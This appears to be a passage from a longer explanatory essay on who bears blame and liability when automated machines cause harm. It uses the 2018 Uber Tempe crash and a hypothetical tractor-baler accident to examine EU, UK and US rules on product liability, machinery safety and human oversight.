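Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for harm involving an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what happened. Taking the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

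The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good test of this idea. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) describes how an Uber test car travelling at 40 mph hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving. The company relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert her. Police concluded that Vasquez had most likely been watching a television programme on a phone.

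At 40 mph, a car covers about 23 metres in 1.3 seconds. Hard braking at seven metres per second squared would stop it in almost exactly that distance, so if the software had braked at once, it might have stopped the car or at least hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. An alert to Vasquez at that moment would have been nearly useless, because if she had taken one second to react, the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. But the NTSB found that the sensors had first detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, and a warning then could have given an attentive driver time to stop.

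A court punished only the driver, Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, and Chesterman reports that its test cars returned to the road after eight months, limited to 25 mph and not driven at night or in wet weather.

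This outcome supports Elish only in part. Vasquez was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road, she had a working brake pedal, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. The agency also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to deal with drivers' complacency. Elish's idea fits the punishment better than the finding of fault, because Vasquez bore all the criminal blame for a failure that others had helped to create.

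The tractor driver in the hayfield could become a crumple zone more easily than Vasquez, who was looking at something unrelated to the job. The driver was checking the bales, which is part of baling, but an investigator who asked only who could have pressed the button would still name the driver.

### Who would pay in Europe?

In many countries, workplace accident insurance would pay the worker first, without proof of fault. The dispute would then be about any further damages and whether the insurer could recover its money from a manufacturer.

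Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

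Under the directive, a court judges whether each product is defective separately, but it must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through a connection between them. A baler's maker that sells a link to tractors can foresee that a tractor will act on the baler's commands, so it would be a weak defence to say that the baler works perfectly by itself. The makers have a better argument if they can show that people reasonably expect the driver to watch for anyone in the way. If the court agreed, it might find neither product defective, and then the worker could not recover damages under the directive.

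Suppose the court instead found both products defective and set damages at 90,000 euros. The worker could claim the full sum from either maker, which could then seek a share from the other. This helps the worker if one maker is bankrupt or hard to sue. It may also make the machines safer. If a cheap warning horn on either machine would have prevented the accident, each maker has a reason to let the other pay for it, but that reason is weaker if either could owe the full damages.

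Victims also get help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as event recorder data. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules are useful when a chain of machines causes harm, because the companies usually hold the records.

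Machines last for decades, however, so many early cases will involve two sets of rules. If the tractor came onto the market in 2020 and the baler in 2027, the new directive would apply only to the baler, and the 1985 law would still cover the tractor. Like the new directive, the 1985 law requires courts to consider all the circumstances, but it doesn't mention connected products.

### Who would have to make the machines safe?

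A court can award damages for harm caused by a baler, but it doesn't change the baler's design. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006.

It deals with interaction more directly than the liability rules do. When machines are arranged and controlled to work as a single whole, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the risks that arise between them. If machines are designed to work together, the stop controls on one must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation.

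The regulation covers the baler but excludes the tractor, which has its own European approval law. It is therefore uncertain whether the pair counts as a single whole. The rule on stop controls wouldn't have helped the worker, because nobody pressed stop. The rule on connections seems to fit best, because an order sent through the connection created the hazard. But that rule appears under the heading "Protection against corruption", among rules on tampering with software and data, so the baler's maker could argue that it doesn't cover an ordinary order to speed up.

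Extra supervision rules apply to machines that drive themselves, such as a driverless orchard sprayer. Where a supervisory function is needed, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and working area, and alerts about danger. The supervisor can stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only if they can see the area directly or through a device. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off, and must carry out its own safety functions even when a supervisor gives an order.

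This division of work is sensible because a distant supervisor is too slow to prevent a collision. The regulation also tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which is close to the job Uber gave Vasquez. But its supervision rules describe one machine and its supervisor, and set no limit on how many machines one person may watch.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

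Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. The duty applies to each system separately, so it doesn't directly address what two systems do together.

The article won't apply directly to the hayfield. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the group of products that must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that only a few general provisions of the Act still apply to machinery. Tractors were already treated this way. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. They will now apply from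 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and toys.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes the change as a reorganisation. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same thing under two laws. Avoiding duplicate checks is reasonable, but as EUROGIP points out, the effect depends on what the Commission writes. It could require oversight of connected machines as a group. Even then, the baler might not be covered, because a simple formula that turns a count of flakes into a speed probably isn't legally an AI system.

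### Insurers pay first on British roads

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to reversing the moral crumple zone. When the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, it must identify a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the driving while the automation is on, but must take over if the vehicle properly signals them to. If nobody aboard has that role, a licensed operator oversees the journey. The Act calls for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

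This Act would protect the driver of a car like the one in Tempe only if the government had authorised the car to drive without constant human monitoring. A test car that depended on a safety driver would not qualify, so somebody in Vasquez's position could still face prosecution.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. So if the interaction between two automated vans causes one to hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian doesn't have to work out which van's software was to blame.

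The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. They could examine both vans, whereas authorisation concerns the individual vehicle. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act is designed for roads and other public places, so it would not help the worker injured on a private farm. A similar insurance rule for connected farm machines would suit the hayfield well, because the worker needs treatment whichever manufacturer made the worse assumption.

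### American rules for one vehicle at a time

The United States has no comparable national law. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) describes a strategy that the Department of Transportation published on 3 September 2026. The strategy creates no binding duties and keeps the usual division of authority. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment, while states handle licensing, registration and traffic law.

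NHTSA has begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles. The Office of Management and Budget's federal agenda lists the work at the pre-proposal stage and scheduled the first notice for October 2026. The notice would ask for comments on how to test vehicles' "behavioral competencies" objectively and repeatably. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) quotes NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Officials hope to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029.

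Certainty for each manufacturer is a good aim, but it favours tests of single vehicles. A company can repeatedly test its own car with a dummy pedestrian, but it can't easily test that car against a rival's next software update. NHTSA could test some encounters between vehicles by specifying a standard opponent, such as a test car that does not give way on a narrow street. This would catch some deadlocks, though two vehicles that each passed this test could still fail against each other.

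Other federal work is mainly about removing requirements written for human drivers. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that people will never drive. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that another agency is preparing rules on the operation, inspection, repair and maintenance of driverless trucks. Fischer expects new voluntary guidance from NHTSA to cover remote operations and software updates. The strategy says that automated vehicles must be able to drive safely without communicating with other vehicles or road infrastructure. This is prudent while few vehicles can communicate, but it does not encourage rival companies to adopt a common way for their vehicles to negotiate.

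NHTSA can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, and Fischer notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may count as evidence of a defect. This power works best when investigators can trace the harm to one vehicle. If two robotaxis each followed the rules but together trapped an ambulance, the agency would have to decide which company's policy was defective, or persuade both companies to change.

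None of these federal vehicle rules applies in the hayfield, because NHTSA regulates vehicles made mainly for public roads. An American worker would usually depend on state workers' compensation, which covers farm workers unevenly, and on a claim against the manufacturers under state product law. In California, the 1977 rule would at least have required an operator at the tractor's controls, but the tractor that hit the worker already had one.
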